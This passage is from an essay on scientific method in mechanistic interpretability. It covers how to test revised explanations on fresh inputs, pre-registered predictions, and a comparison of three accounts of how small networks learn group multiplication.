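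New inputs are most useful when competing explanations predict different results for them. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An explanation that names the wrong input can still satisfy a formal definition of causal abstraction, but it makes false predictions once the inputs differ. One commenter suggests adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The author replies that this would make the predictions correct, but the explanation would still describe the mechanism badly. Similarly, narrowing an explanation after a failure may make it safe to use without making it right about the cause.

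A researcher with a revised explanation should therefore name at least one rival and look for an input or an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with their lists of foods, where the position, the name and the pointer each led to a different answer. Without such a comparison, a modest claim is safer. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging interpretability claims, recommends writing "a circuit" that is faithful under a stated procedure, rather than "the circuit", unless the researcher has compared at least two procedures with different assumptions.

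### Fresh data after every revision

Once a researcher revises an explanation to fit the held-out prompts it failed on, the held-out set has become training data. A better score on that set then shows only that the researcher fitted the explanation to it.

The same thing happens, more slowly, if the researcher sees only the scores. Suppose someone writes 20 revised versions of an explanation, each of which would correctly predict the model's behaviour on 80% of all possible prompts. None is better than the others. The researcher tests them all on the same 200 held-out prompts, where the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of:

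√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028

If the 20 versions make their errors independently, the best one will score about 85% on average. The researcher will probably keep it and report a five-point improvement, which will disappear on new prompts. In practice, revisions share many of their errors, so the false gain is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions tried.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing each revision on a new sample, or by keeping one set unused until the explanation is final. For a task like IOI, a program can easily generate new sentences from the old templates, though these won't show whether the revision holds for other prompt variants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give their top mark for fruitfulness only to methods that reward predicting new phenomena, even on test data chosen to break the explanation. Methods that reward success on ordinary held-out data get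 the middle mark.

Researchers can also commit to a test in advance. For *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, the researchers wrote six predictions for each model, each with a numerical pass mark. They stored these in version control before computing any held-out results for that model. They then tested each prediction once and reported the failures as well as the successes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that such pass marks stop researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

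Committing to predictions in advance is only worthwhile if the researchers also report the failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) does this by listing every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers had specified a result that would count as a refutation for seven groups of predictions, and that result occurred for two of them.

Unplanned findings need their own rule because researchers can't register a prediction about something they haven't noticed yet. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of models repairing code rather than of interpretability, allowed each unplanned finding one new test. The test excluded the outputs that had suggested the finding, and a finding that failed was not tested again. The test reused the same programming tasks, so it guards against findings that arose by chance in the original outputs, but not against findings that hold only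 for those tasks.

There seems to be no published count of how often interpretability papers test a revised explanation on fresh inputs. The papers above don't show that this practice is common, since researchers who register their predictions are unlikely to be typical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give circuit analysis in general their lowest mark for fruitfulness, which their rubric reserves for methods that assess only fit to current data. MIB's private test sets are an exception, but they test submitted circuits, not whether a particular revision was an improvement.

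### Three accounts of one network

Group multiplication is a good case for applying these tests because researchers have proposed three successive accounts of how small networks learn it. The best-studied version uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Researchers still use this task. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, which leaves 8,640 for testing.

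Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with matrices, which are grids of numbers:

1. Turn each rearrangement into a matrix.
2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

The sum is highest for the right answer because undoing that answer returns every object to its original place. With the simplest kind of matrix, the sum is the number of objects in their original place, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

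The evidence for this account was good by the usual standards. In the main network studied, two patterns predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the rest of the variation did not change the loss, so treating it as noise seemed safe. But the account didn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication in the second step.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, proposed instead that the network works by a process of elimination. A typical neuron responds to a coset, which is a set of rearrangements such as all those that move the first object to third place. The neuron is silent if the combined rearrangement is in that set. Otherwise it can become active, and it then raises the scores of all the answers outside the set. The right answer gets a higher score from every active neuron, while each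 wrong answer gets one from only some of them.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues) concluded that both earlier accounts had correctly described individual neurons but not how they work together. They found that the matrices always move a small set of arrows onto one another. In the main case, there are five arrows, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. If every pair is covered and the neurons have the right weights, the correct answer scores highest by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs.

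Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by using them to prove minimum accuracies for 100 trained networks. Running every input gave the exact accuracy, 100% on average, in 2.20 seconds per network. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average. The proof based on cosets never guaranteed more than 0%, and the researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone either. Time is the measure of complexity here, since running every input amounts to listing every case.

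The average of 50.4% is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failed networks did not fit their account, because either a quantity that should have been the same for all the neurons varied or some pairs of arrows had no neuron. Excluding these networks raised the average guarantee to 91.7% for the remaining 55.

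Excluding these networks looks like monster-barring, because Wu and colleagues identified the two faults after the proofs had failed. But the networks with the first fault also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had left them with a worse solution. Wu and colleagues also claim to understand only about half of the networks, so they don't count the excluded ones as successes. A stronger check would be to train another 100 networks, look for the two faults, and, before running the proofs, predict which networks will get a high guarantee.

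The new account also explains why networks learn some kinds of matrix more often than others, though it wasn't designed to. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another kind of the same size. In the new account, the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. Ranking all the kinds by the size of their smallest set of arrows gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. This isn't strictly a prediction, because the frequencies were already known, but the researchers worked out the account from the networks' weights rather than fitting it to the frequencies.

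The comparison with cosets depends partly on how Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs, because they had to turn an informal explanation into a formal one. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. A guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% therefore shows that the coset account, at least in their version, is incomplete, but not that it is false. They also showed that the account would imply perfect accuracy under several added conditions, but the real networks didn't match those conditions closely.

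A further experiment weakens the original evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions on a network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing the interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the account, although failing them would have counted against it. Few explanations of language models have been checked with this kind of control, in which researchers run the same test where they know the explanation is false.

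In the group task, researchers can rule out failures on unseen inputs by running all 14,400 pairs, so the only new test cases they need are newly trained networks. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A researcher who revises an explanation of such a model cannot check every input, and has to choose new ones for which the old explanation, the revision and its rivals make different predictions.
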